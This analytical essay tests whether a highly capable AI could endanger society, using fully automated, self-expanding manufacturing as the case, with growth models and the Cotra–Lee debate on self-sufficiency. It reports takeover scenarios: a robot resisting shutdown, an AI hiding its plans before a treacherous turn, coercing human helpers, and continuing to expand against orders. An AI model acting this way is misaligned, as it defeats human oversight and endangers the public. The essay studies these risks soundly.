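# Would a sufficiently intelligent AI endanger society? The argument, tested on self-expanding manufacturing

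## What is the argument that a highly intelligent AI would be dangerous?

The argument is that a machine that could do most of the thinking that people do, but better or more cheaply, could gain a great deal of power, and that this power might serve ends most people would reject, whether the machine's own or its owners'. Writers on the subject usually discuss this in the abstract, which makes it hard to check. It is easier to check against one demanding task, expanding manufacturing without human labour.

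Suppose that a company or a government gives an AI system money, some land and one instruction: expand the production of machines, from mines to finished robots and machine tools, without hiring anyone to do the work. The system would have to plan production across many plants. An electric motor needs copper wire, magnets, bearings and sheet steel, each from a different plant. Each plant needs machines and electricity of its own, and a shortage at one idles the others. The system would also have to do research, because ore from a new pit behaves differently in the furnace, and a motor that relies on a scarce magnet material needs a new design when the supplier stops delivering. At the start, people own nearly everything the system needs, so it would have to buy and lease, apply for permits, and bargain with suppliers who know that it is in a hurry. It would also have to direct excavators,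 furnaces, lorries and robots, and guard them.

Almost all of these skills are useful outside manufacturing. A system that can find the bottleneck in its own copper supply can also find one in an enemy's ammunition supply. Bargaining with suppliers is similar to lobbying ministers, and a plant that makes robot arms could make drones. Muehlhauser and Bostrom argue in *Why We Need Friendly AI* that a superintelligent AI (one far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task) might quickly overtake humanity in manufacturing and harvesting resources, as well as in scientific discovery, social aptitude and strategic action. One skill can also lead to others. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading guide to Bostrom's later book, gives the example of an AI with strong AI research skills, which might build itself the social skills it lacked.

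The task also removes a restraint on ordinary firms, because a factory network without workers has no employees who can strike, leak documents or refuse an order. Mining companies and carmakers already run long supply chains, but thousands of employees do the work.

Several specialised systems might be able to do the job instead of one broadly capable system. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote some of the central texts in this debate, allows in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) that systems that can think only about a restricted set of problems may be feasible. One program could schedule the trains and another tune the furnaces while people coordinated them, which would be much safer. But coordinating them is the hardest part of the job, and the more of it the employer hands over to software, the more general that software has to be.

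### Four premises

The argument from here to danger has four premises.

1. Broad cognitive ability can become physical and political power.
2. The AI system, or the people who command it, would have goals that such power serves.
3. Those goals would conflict with other people's interests.
4. Nobody would stop the system, or its commanders, in time.

The argument needs all four premises to be true. If each has an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones above it, the chance that all four are true is about 41 per cent. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reached a much-discussed estimate by multiplying the probabilities of a similar series of premises.

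The factory case bears most directly on premise 1. Its physical half depends on what production without people would need, how fast it could grow, and whether greater intelligence could get around slow experiments and scarce materials. Its political half depends on whether an AI could overpower governments and armed forces, which also bears on premise 4. Premises 2 and 3 depend on whether an AI would seek power for its own goals or, if not, whether a small group would use an obedient AI to take power. The rest of premise 4 depends on laws, rivals and caution.

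Critics probably attack premise 2 most, in the version where the goals are the AI's own. ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) reports that many AI researchers see much less danger in AI agents suddenly deciding to end humanity than in people, nations or groups using AI against their adversaries. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a Utrecht University blog post by Responsible Intelligent Systems, argues on technical grounds that an algorithm's goal has meaning only within its search space, the set of options its designers defined for it. More computing power will never lead a chess program to consider a move outside the game, because it searches only chess positions and its goal does not apply elsewhere.

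That seems right about chess programs, but it applies much less to the factory system, which can't do its job unless its options involve suppliers, officials, power lines and rival buyers.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report an objection to premise 1, that even the most brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change an economy. The objection is serious, and it is the reason for testing the argument on self-expanding manufacturing, where the factory system would take over exactly that work. If AI can do the work, the objection is much weaker, but if it cannot, premise 1 is doubtful however intelligent the system is.

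Some critics reject the whole argument. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, told the Associated Press, in a report carried by ABC News, that the doomsday arguments are science fiction and help the leading labs recruit. He may be right about recruiting, but his objection doesn't identify which premise is false. The physicist Michael Nielsen takes the risk seriously, but in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023) he judges the current arguments on both sides to be weak, which he blames more on the difficulty of the problem than on the people working on it.

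### Intelligence, agents and goals

In this argument, "intelligence" has the narrow meaning that Bostrom (2012) gives it in *The Superintelligent Will*, "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". It is competence at reaching goals, whatever they are, and it does not require consciousness. A system with no inner experience could still choose better mine sites than a geologist and negotiate better deals than a purchasing manager. Proving that machines cannot feel anything would therefore not refute any of the argument's four premises.

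Intelligence in this sense also doesn't include good values. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that a system's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be. One objection is that a fully rational being would grasp moral truths and act on them. Bostrom answers that even if such truths exist and motivate whoever understands them, a system might reason superbly about means and ends yet lack the faculty for understanding moral truths. The thesis removes one reason for confidence that premise 3 is false, but it is only about what is possible, not how likely a bad goal is.

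Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do people's cognitive work at a competitive cost. Rendall and colleagues define it by performance alone, as AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Cost also matters to a factory, which would not replace its engineers with a more expensive system. Superintelligence is a much higher standard. Bostrom points out that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, does not meet it because it is good at only one thing, and that a corporation does not because its parts are too loosely joined to make a single intellect.

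An agent is a system that chooses and takes actions in pursuit of a goal, usually over many steps, whereas a simpler program would only answer a question. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro based his account of AI risk on this idea. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, Omohundro (2009) defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whether it is built from neural networks or theorem provers.

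A misaligned system pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend, and it can do so without malice. If the owners of the factory system reward it for the number of machines it ships, and it learns to ship machines that fail within a week, it is misaligned in a small way. A system that keeps expanding after its owners tell it to stop has the same kind of fault, but with far higher stakes.

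### An AI with its own goals, and an AI that obeys

The danger can arise in two ways, both of which Bostrom described in 2003. The creators of a superintelligence might build it to serve only a select group. Or a well-meaning team might make a mistake in its goal system and give it the top goal of manufacturing paperclips, which leads it to turn first the earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. The paperclip story became famous as a parable of misalignment, but it also literally describes self-expanding manufacturing.

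When an AI is obedient, alignment (the work of making AI pursue the goals its makers intend) does not protect the public. A factory system that does exactly what a general orders will build the general's drones, and better alignment will make those drones more reliable. Nielsen argues that superintelligence would be dangerous even if it were only a tool, because it would amplify the power of every individual and group that had it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) treats takeover by AI and takeover by the humans who control it as separate problems, and rejects the view that everything depends on alignment.

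When humans control the AI, premises 2 and 3 need little defense, because we don't need a theory of machine motivation to believe that some people want power over others. The dispute is then about premises 1 and 4. When the AI pursues its own goals, all four premises need defending.

In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) make the same distinction between misuse and misalignment, and add a class of systemic risks that no single actor intends, such as mass unemployment. They also warn that real cases will combine these causes. A coup that relies on a half-understood AI could easily begin as misuse and end as misalignment.

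### How bad is "dangerous"?

Much of the disagreement about AI risk arises because people have different outcomes in mind. The least severe outcome that matters here is serious damage from which society recovers, as when an AI system poisons a river basin, blacks out a region, or helps someone fight a war. Grey and Segerie call a harm catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but society can still eventually recover.

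Loss of control is worse, even if nobody dies. People could no longer change society's course, because an AI, or a regime that commanded one, would control the electricity supply, the food system and the weapons. Extinction is the most severe grade. Grey and Segerie classify both as existential risks, along with a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove, because humanity could never recover its full potential after any of them.

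Evidence that an AI could cause one grade of harm does not show that it could cause the next. A system might be able to wreck a power grid but have no means of governing a country. Deliberately causing human extinction would require even more. An AI that depended on human technicians for its electricity would destroy itself by killing them, so it would first need the physical infrastructure to survive and multiply without people. This is another reason to study the factory case. A reckless system, or a reckless group with an engineered virus, might still cause an extinction that it would not survive.

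### From Turing to Bostrom

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science, set out the core of the worry in 1951. He thought that thinking machines would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect them to take control at some stage (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). Wilks (2019) quotes another warning from the same year, in which Turing imagined people keeping the machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but thought that even then the human species should feel greatly humbled.

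The statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine far better than people at all intellectual work could design better machines than they can, because designing machines is intellectual work. He expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow and leave human intelligence far behind. In quotations collected by organism.earth, he calls it more probable than not that such a machine will exist within the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date. Good favored building one, and *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) begins with the claim that the survival of man depends on doing so early.

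Neither of them said much about why a machine's goals should bring it into conflict with people. Omohundro addressed that question in 2008 with the example of a robot that only plays chess. A robot that has been switched off wins no more games, so by its own standard it has reason to resist anyone using Turing's power switch. Omohundro expected it to copy itself onto other machines and steal resources as well. Bostrom restated the point in 2012 as instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with many different final goals would share some intermediate ones. He noted that better technology and more resources both help with physical construction.

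Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, described how an AI might avoid being stopped. An AI with a "decisive strategic advantage" has a lead so large that any attempt to stop it will fail. One without that lead might hide its plans until it had grown strong enough, and then make what Bostrom called a treacherous turn. This supports premise 4, because the people in charge would see no reason to act while they still could. An argument map of the book, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, includes the premise that an early superintelligence would be clever enough, and have enough physical power, to take control of everything useful on earth, people included. Premise 1 is much weaker and easier to defend, because it requires only enough power to do great harm.

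### AI agents in December 2026

As of December 2026, AI agents are strong at work that happens on a computer. They write software, including software for building AI, and Rendall and colleagues see the crucial role of coding agents as arguably an early stage of the feedback that Good described. A 2023 survey of 2,778 experts estimated a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Forecasts have since moved rapidly to earlier dates, and a few researchers maintain that AGI is already here. People also try to put these systems to dangerous uses. In September, ABC News reported that Anthropic had blocked a request for help with research meant to make the chikungunya virus progressively more harmful. The systems' weaknesses are just as relevant to the factory case. Their abilities develop unevenly, and Rendall and colleagues point to extensive evidence that clever adversaries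 can manipulate even the most advanced models, which is a serious flaw in a system that has to bargain with strangers. No AI yet runs a mine, a smelter and a machine works without people, who still dig the ore, repair the furnaces and replace worn bearings.

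## What would an AI need in order to run and expand manufacturing without people?

To manage without any people, an AI would need to be self-sufficient, as Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, defined the term in January 2026. She defines a self-sufficient AI population as AI systems plus the chips, power plants, factories and robots that would let them keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human being suddenly died. Self-sufficiency therefore depends on what equipment exists as well as on how intelligent the AI is. An AI that knew how to run every power station would still not be self-sufficient if people had kept those jobs and there were no robots to take over.

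The factory system could do its job by buying what it couldn't make, without meeting this standard. But people can refuse to sell, so the more it has to buy, the easier it is for them to stop it.

### Closure, and why the last few per cent are the hardest

Closure is the share of its parts, materials and energy that a production system can make itself. A machine shop that can cut every steel part of its lathes, but buys the bearings and electronics, has high closure by weight and still can't copy itself. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the record of a NASA summer study, adds that a self-copying factory must supply its own energy and control, and make enough of each part fast enough.

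Adding a machine to make a missing part often creates a need for more parts. A factory that lacks ball bearings can add a grinding machine to make them, but the grinder has an abrasive wheel, a precision spindle and a controller, and each of those takes other machines to make. Freitas and Gilbreath show that the list of parts stays finite only if each part calls for fewer than one new part on average. If that average is r, the list grows by a factor of 1/(1 − r). A list of 1,000 parts grows to 2,000 if r is 0.5 and to 10,000 if r is 0.9, and at 1 it grows without limit. The world economy makes all its own machines, so the full list must be finite, but the NASA team did not know how small a self-sufficient piece of the economy could be.

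Rare materials cause the same trouble. The team calculated how many kilograms of lunar soil a factory would have to process to get enough of one element for a kilogram of machinery:

soil needed = (element's share of the machinery) ÷ (element's share of the soil × extraction efficiency)

In the team's data, lunar soil is 13.2 per cent iron but has only 14.4 parts per million of copper, and extraction recovers 93 per cent of each. Supplying the iron for a machine that is half iron by weight therefore takes about 4 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine, while supplying the copper for one that is just 1 per cent copper takes about 750. For whole factories, 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machinery gave more than 90 per cent closure. Full closure took 2,984 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machinery for a factory using the 84 elements in the team's model of American industry, and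 45 for a design using only 18 elements. It might therefore be cheaper to import the last 5 to 10 per cent. The team called these imports "vitamin parts", meaning light items that are hard to make, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

Raw materials would be easier to get on Earth, where geology has already concentrated copper into ore. Vitamins such as chips and specialised chemicals would still be almost as hard to get, because the difficulty lies in the equipment and skill needed to make them.

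### From quartz to a chip

Of the parts that a self-expanding factory would have to get from outside, chips matter most, because the AI runs on them. Making them starts at a quartz mine, where people maintain the drills and lorries. An electric furnace heats the quartz with carbon, which removes the oxygen and leaves silicon that is about 99 per cent pure. Chips need much purer silicon, so a chemical plant converts it into a volatile compound, distils that, and turns it back into solid silicon. Another plant melts the silicon in a crucible of exceptionally pure quartz, pulls out a single large crystal and saws it into wafers. Machines do most of this work, but people reline the furnaces, replace the crucibles and work out why a crystal is flawed.

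In the chip plant, or fab, machines coat each wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, project a pattern onto it, etch the pattern into the surface and add thin layers of metal or insulator, repeating the cycle dozens of times. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light, and *The Silicon Leash*, a blog post, reports that only one company, ASML, makes the machines that use it. ASML has more than 5,000 suppliers, and a leading fab costs $20 billion to $40 billion and takes three to five years to build. Other machines then cut up the wafer, test the chips and package them. Electricians and technicians install the chips in a data centre, and people also build and repair its cooling and power supply.

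The people in a fab set up equipment, trace the causes of bad batches and repair what breaks, but few of them handle wafers. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of self-copying machinery by Freitas and Merkle (2004), already described fabs as approaching full automation. Building the fab's equipment depends more on manual work. In 2004, routing cables, mounting optics and fitting sensors were still largely manual jobs, and a lithography machine needs all three.

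### Factories designed to copy themselves

The mathematician John von Neumann was the first to study self-copying machines seriously. He imagined a machine in a "sea" of spare parts. It follows an instruction tape, picking up parts, throwing back the wrong ones and joining the right ones together. When the new machine is complete, the old one copies the tape into it and switches it on. Von Neumann also proved that self-reproduction is logically possible in an abstract grid of cells, each with 29 possible states.

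But his imagined machine is given ready-made parts. Freitas and Gilbreath describe an extreme case, in which a robot completes a copy of itself just by pushing a fuse into a second robot. The robot reproduces, but nearly all the manufacturing has happened elsewhere.

In 1980 the NASA team tried to design a factory that would make its own parts from lunar soil. A rocket would deliver a 100-ton "seed", and robots would spend a year paving the ground and unpacking it into a disc 120 metres across, under a roof of solar cells. Mining robots would feed soil to a chemical plant, other machines would cast and cut the parts, and robots would assemble them. The seed would run on about 1.7 megawatts and make 100 tons of its own components a year, enough for one copy. Freitas and Merkle explain that the team aimed for 100 per cent closure, meaning the factory would supply all its own materials, parts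 and energy, whereas earlier studies of space manufacturing had assumed 90 to 96 per cent. The team achieved this on paper by designing the factory to need no exotic elements and including a 7-ton chip plant.

Beyond the seed itself, Earth would have to supply at most information. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe versions in which the factory runs itself, people on Earth operate it by remote control, or a human crew lives in it. They say the seed's 100-ton mass and one-year copying time were trial values, and that they chose 100 tons partly because it was roughly what four Apollo missions could land and partly because a former head of NASA had mentioned it in public.

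The chip plant is probably the weakest part of the design as a guide to the AI case. It was meant to make electronics for a factory that the team thought it could describe in 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes. Storing an AI model with a trillion parameters takes about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, and running it takes more. A factory that makes the chips for its own AI needs a much better chip plant than one that makes only its own controllers.

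In *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (2016), Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues proposed starting with equipment that can't copy itself and improving it over six generations, or about 20 years. The first load sent to the Moon would weigh about 7.7 tonnes and include excavators, a metals refinery, two chemical plants, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots. These would build a cruder second generation, 2.5 times as heavy because the first lunar alloys would be poor. The share of electronics made on the Moon would rise from 90 per cent in the third generation to 95, 99 and then 100 per cent. Until then, whatever couldn't be made on the Moon would come from Earth, including the robots' cameras, motors, sensors and computers, and the chips to build the first lunar lithography machines. The whole plan would require launching 12 to 41 tonnes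 from Earth.

Metzger and colleagues insist that the industry must eventually reach full closure because its imports would otherwise grow as fast as it does. An industry that imports 1 per cent of its mass needs about a thousand times as many imports after doubling in size ten times. The problem for the lunar colony is the cost of rockets, while a factory system on Earth would depend more and more on its chip suppliers.

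Their plan also has weaknesses. It assumes printers that make 0.5 kilograms of parts an hour, but commercial printers managed only 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms. At that rate, one generation could take ten years to build the next. They suggest casting most parts instead. They leave out the cost of developing the technology and of paying the operators on Earth who would control the robots at first.

Nobody has built either factory. The closest real example is from Fanuc, a Japanese robot maker, which in 1981 opened a plant where robots built other robots, with nobody present for one or two of every three shifts. According to Freitas and Merkle, the plant was not economically competitive and closed, and Fanuc tried again in 1998 with a two-armed robot that assembled smaller ones. But the parts still came from elsewhere, as they do in von Neumann's sea.

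### Ten years or fifty?

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population could exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered robots and self-driving cars for years, puts the chance of one within twenty years at less than 10 per cent. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens. They debated the question in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, published in the magazine *Asterisk* in 2026.

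In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra observes that removing all the people from any major economic sector has always reduced its output to zero. Tractors multiply a farmer's harvest, for example, but they still need farmers to run them. She uses "adequacy" to mean the point at which machines can first keep a sector running without people, even if only barely. She expects AI to reach adequacy in AI research well before it does in chip and power production.

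Lee is pessimistic largely because he has watched machines work well but spread slowly. Six years before the debate, he saw small robots delivering lunches on a university campus and thought they would soon be everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot since, but the robots still aren't everywhere. Cotra expects more pressure to adopt automation in the AI industry, where firms are short of chips and keen to automate. In her January post, she doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption by more than a couple of years once AI had the necessary skills.

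### Hands

Cotra suspects that today's humanoid robots are useless mainly because they have bad brains, which AGI would fix. There is a good case for this. People already drive excavators and operate on patients by remote control, and an AI that can do all remote work should be able to learn the same controls. It also wouldn't need a humanlike hand for most factory jobs. A robot arm can carry a welding torch or a screwdriver bolted to its wrist, and people who have lost their hands farm and weld with metal hooks that have no sense of touch, because their intelligence makes up for much of the clumsiness.

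The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba, thinks robots' bodies are a serious problem too. *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* points out that after more than six decades of research, the usual robot hand is still a pair of parallel jaws. Engineers have built many hands with jointed fingers, but none has been strong and durable enough for real industrial work or shown much general dexterity. Brooks also thinks companies are collecting the wrong data. They train robots on videos of people's hands, which record movement but not force or touch, while a human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch alone, according to Fortune. He calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to do manual jobs as well as people and more cheaply within decades.

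He has a commercial interest, since his own company sells wheeled warehouse robots, but his facts about hands are hard to dismiss. His forecast looks less reliable. He cites a list of fifteen everyday tasks as a test of dexterity. His colleague Benjie Holson drew up the list in 2025, and within months the company Physical Intelligence had robots doing many of the tasks with cameras and simple grippers.

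Brooks is also arguing against a humanoid that takes over an existing job without any change to how the work is done. A system that builds new factories can change the work by fitting connectors that lock with a push, replacing whole modules instead of repairing them in place, and using as few loose cables as possible. Lee accepts a version of this point, and says that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if someone gave the world's machines bigger knobs. Poor hands would be the biggest problem in old plants, where a technician has to reach behind a panel and find a bolt by feel, and the system would start with a lot of these plants.

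### Repairs

Lee worries at least as much about robots breaking down. He contrasts a human body, which can work for decades, with a prototype that costs perhaps a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a battery and needs repair after a few days. If an elbow motor fails every week, the robot isn't worth having.

A system without people has to meet a stricter standard than profitability, because robots must also do the repairs. Suppose a robot fails after 168 hours of work. If fixing it, including making the spare parts, takes 17 hours of robot labour, the fleet spends about a tenth of its work on repairs and can grow. If fixing it takes 168 hours, the fleet can do nothing but repairs, and if it takes longer, the fleet shrinks. Smarter AI can reduce the repair time by diagnosing faults early and designing parts that are easy to replace. But it can't learn how a bearing, furnace, pump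 or transformer behaves after ten years without some kind of long test.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the fabs. Lee's reason is that thousands of people in Taiwan each know details about particular machines, such as the setting that prevents a certain fault. This is tacit knowledge, skill that people can't easily put into words.

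Cotra answers that automating those workers' jobs would be profitable, so companies would train AI on this knowledge while the workers were still there. Cotra also argues that a sufficiently general AI could relearn the rest as people first learned it, by reading, experimenting and making mistakes. Lee doubts that wages are holding chip production back. Cotra and the interviewer, Clara Collier, reply that the gain would come from building more fabs, including in countries that lack trained staff.

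I think Cotra has the stronger argument about the fabs themselves, but her first answer changes what the danger would look like. An AI that learns from working technicians needs years of access to the plants with the owners' consent, and it can't get the knowledge by seizing the buildings. Her answer is also weaker for the thousands of small firms that supply a fab. A firm that makes one kind of valve may have no reason to record what its best fitter knows, and Collier raises the same doubt about upstream components in general. For those firms, the argument depends on Cotra's second answer, an AI that learns new trades quickly by itself.

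### How many people would it still need?

Many of the jobs robots do worst are scattered across the world. Lee mentions climbing poles to replace cables and working in crawl spaces, and says that if the system needs a material from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine. A robot might do 99 per cent of the work there and still need a person for the rest.

Cotra guesses that today's AI population depends on tens of millions of people. If the figure is 30 million and machines take over 99 per cent of the hours, the remaining work would fill 300,000 full-time jobs. The headcount would be higher, because a worker who is needed for five minutes a day in Chile can't spend the rest of the day working in Taiwan. Lee therefore thinks an AI-run society would need far more than a few thousand human workers, and perhaps tens of millions. Cotra finds it plausible that thousands would be enough,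 alongside millions of robots.

They agree that before robots can do everything, there could be a stage when an AI makes all the high-level decisions and directs people who wear cameras and earpieces and need no expertise of their own. Lee thinks this would be possible in theory a decade or more before full automation, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. This stage weakens the protection that clumsy robots seem to offer. If an AI needs tens of millions of workers, they can strike, and no one could easily coerce them all. A few thousand would be easier to coerce, and Cotra points out that a small number of willing or frightened helpers might then be enough for an AI takeover. An AI that still needed people would have a strong reason to keep them alive, but it wouldn't have the same reason to leave them free.

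Lee and Cotra also roughly agree on what evidence would settle their dispute. Both would watch how many humanoid robots companies build and what the robots can do. Lee would pay particular attention to how much the robots cost and how easy they are to repair, while Cotra would focus on whether their hands and general skills improve. She also wants someone to map the whole supply chain behind AI and count the people in it each year, which would track the danger more directly than any test of intelligence.

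### Starting from scrap

In a more extreme scenario, an AI begins with a handful of robots in a world emptied of people. The robots would build more robots from car parts, run on existing solar panels, and make simple chips long before good ones. Supporters argue that modern supply chains are complicated because complexity is cheap at scale, and that an AI with enough time could use worse methods. For example, it could make chips with electron-beam lithography, which draws the pattern with a moving beam, instead of copying ASML's machines. The equipment is simpler, though far too slow for mass production.

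Sceptics reply that each generation of scavenged robots would be less precise than the last, and that the first ones would wear out while building the second. The loss of precision isn't inevitable, because toolmakers have long made accurate tools with less accurate ones, for instance by grinding three rough plates against one another in turn until all three are flat. Metzger and colleagues' lunar machines also get worse before they improve, though people on Earth send them chips and advice in the meantime.

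Replacing chips and robots as they wear out is the harder problem. An electron beam replaces only one step of chipmaking, and the AI would still need pure silicon, clean chemicals, vacuum pumps and steady power. It would have to get all of that working before its existing chips and robots failed, and then make new ones faster than the old ones failed. The large stock of chips already in data centres might give it years, if the power stayed on. It would have much less time if people were still alive and hostile, so scavenging is a more plausible way for it to survive a catastrophe than to cause one.

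## How fast could an automated industrial base grow?

If machines could do all the work, the growth of a factory system would depend on how much equipment it takes to make more equipment, and how long that takes. Ordinary industry is also limited by labor, because new plants need workers and factories can't produce them. Most researchers who have estimated growth without this limit get a doubling time of one to two years, whereas physical output today takes decades to double.

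### The growth equation

Suppose at first that people consume nothing. Everything that industry makes then has one of three uses. Other industries use it up, as carmakers use up steel, or it replaces equipment that has worn out, or it becomes new equipment and lets industry produce more next year:

output = intermediate inputs + replacement of worn capital + new capital

In symbols this is x = Ax + Dx + gKx, or, rearranged,

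(I − A − D)x = gKx

- x is the list of what each industry produces in a year.
- A holds the intermediate inputs. Its entry for steel and cars is the dollars of steel that go into a dollar's worth of cars.
- K holds the capital. Its entry for presses and cars is the dollars' worth of presses that a carmaker must own to make a dollar's worth of cars a year.
- D holds the replacements, meaning the dollars' worth of each kind of equipment that wears out in a year for each dollar of output.
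- I is the identity matrix, which works like the number 1.
- g is the growth rate per year.

The last term is gKx because the stock of equipment, Kx, has to grow at the rate g if every industry does.

Official accounts supply A, D and K, so the unknowns are g and the mix of industries in x. A poor mix slows growth because, for example, steel piles up while factories wait for machine tools. The fastest rate that any mix can sustain is the von Neumann growth rate. John von Neumann, who also imagined a self-copying machine in a sea of parts, worked out how to calculate it.

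An invented economy with two industries, materials and machines, makes the method easier to follow. Each unit of materials uses up 0.2 units of materials, and each machine uses up 0.4. Capital consists only of machines. Making one unit of materials a year takes 1.2 of them, making one machine a year takes 0.8, and a tenth of them wear out every year. If m is the output of materials and n the output of machines, then

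materials: m = 0.2m + 0.4n, so m = 0.5n

machines: n = (g + 0.1)(1.2m + 0.8n) = 1.4(g + 0.1)n

Dividing the second line by n leaves 1.4(g + 0.1) = 1, so g is 0.61 and the economy doubles every 1.13 years.

If people take half the machines for their own use, 1.4(g + 0.1) equals 0.5 instead of 1. Growth falls to 0.26 per year, and doubling takes 2.7 years. Growth drops by more than half because worn machines still need replacing at the same rate.

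Delays also slow growth. If every machine takes six months to install, the machines made today must supply an economy that will be e^(0.5g) times as large when they start work. The condition becomes 1.4(g + 0.1)e^(0.5g) = 1, which gives a growth rate of 0.47 and a doubling time of about 1.5 years.

Longer working hours have the opposite effect. If each machine ran twice as many hours a week, the economy would need half as many machines for the same output. Without the delay, and if machines wore out only with age, the growth rate would rise to 1.33 per year and the economy would double in about six months.

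### The calculation for American industry

Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, has solved the equation for the United States. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) summarises the results, and his four-part series *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives the details. He used the official 2017 input-output table, which records what each of 398 industries buys from every other. He added data on each industry's equipment, how fast it wears out and how many hours plants run. He also included about $7 trillion of roads, water systems and public power stations, which private firms rely on but do not own. He assumed that production methods stay as they were in 2017, except that machines replace the workers.

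Binder assumes a robot body that costs $30,000 and works around the clock, for as many hours as about four full-time workers. At $30 an hour, it would pay for itself in about six weeks. The AI controlling it runs in a data centre, where one server costs $425,000, including its share of the building and power supply, and replaces about 130 workers. The figure of 130 comes from Carlsmith's 2020 estimate of how much computing would match a human brain.

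Binder then adds the costs one at a time. The table gives growth rates per year, with doubling times in brackets.

| Costs included | Plants run day and night, with stops for maintenance | Plants never stop |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 (10 months) | 1.38 (6 months) |
| + robots and computing | 0.79 (11 months) | 1.26 (7 months) |
| + doubled capital costs in mining and fuel | 0.70 (12 months) | 1.20 (7 months) |
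| + delays in construction and delivery | 0.59 (14 months) | 0.95 (9 months) |
| + consumption | 0.32 (26 months) | 0.57 (15 months) |

His main estimate is the fourth row, 0.59 to 0.95 a year, which means doubling in 9 months to 1.2 years. The fifth row uses a standard economic model of how much people would choose to save. Similar calculations for 16 rich countries, with free labour and present working hours, give an average of 0.54, from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, so the result doesn't depend on some peculiarity of American industry.

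In Binder's figures, a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46. He writes that this change would not be significant, but although growth would still be very fast, the price of machine labour clearly matters.

The whole table assumes that robots can do every job in mining, construction, power generation and manufacturing. Cotra and Lee disagree about whether they can, and an input-output table cannot settle that. Binder has shown that, if robots could do those jobs, the amount of equipment industry needs would not limit growth to a few per cent a year.

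In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder also lets production methods change. Factories without people need no offices or canteens, and an economy that doubles every year gains little from machines that last thirty years. Some older methods would also become attractive again. A 1947 steel mill employed many more people than a modern one but needed less equipment per ton, which is an advantage when robots are cheap. With these changes, he gets a growth rate between 1 and 2 per year, or doubling in four to eight months. This estimate is less certain than the main one because it relies on comparing goods across seventy years and guessing how flimsy a machine can be.

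### Starting from today's economy

Today's economy has the wrong mix of industries for such growth. Construction makes up about 5 per cent of American output and machinery about 1 per cent, but in Binder's fastest-growing economy they make up 20 and 17 per cent. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he looks for the quickest way to shift from today's mix to that one, using a coarser table of 71 industries and keeping consumption at or above its present level.

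Machinery and metals double within months because they start small. Utilities are the slowest of the industries that matter, since they are already large and power stations need a lot of capital, so Binder uses them to measure the whole economy. With plausible delays and savings, their output takes four to five years to double. If half of all output is invested and new capital takes six months to come into use, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes another 2.3.

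He also has a simpler model, in which an automated sector starts from nothing, reinvests everything it makes and receives a share s of national income every year. If the economy needs k dollars of capital for each dollar of yearly output, the new sector catches up with the old economy after

t = (1/g) × ln(1 + gk/s) years

Because s is inside the logarithm, starting small adds little time. Binder calculates about five years if investors put in 13 per cent of national income, and about twelve years if they put in 0.1 per cent.

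This seems to favour the factory system, which would begin as a single project. But the formula treats all capital as interchangeable, as if a dollar's worth of lorries could replace a dollar's worth of lithography machines. A small project would lack most of the industries it needed, so it could keep to this schedule only while others sold it the parts it couldn't make.

### From directed workers to tiny machines

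Binder starts with an economy that no longer needs workers. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a Forethought research note they describe as rough, starts when workers are still needed. They expect three stages.

In the first, AI directs human workers through phones and sensors. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this would make workers about twice as productive and firms about three times as productive. They also expect the number of manual workers to double as AI takes over office jobs. Together, these changes would raise physical output about tenfold.

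Tenfold looks too high. Binder cites American data in which a plant at the 90th percentile makes only about 50 per cent more than the average plant from the same inputs. He thinks better management and similar changes could close about a third of the gap between good and bad plants. Better-directed workers would still need ore, electricity and machines, and better instructions cannot get ten times as much steel from the same furnaces.

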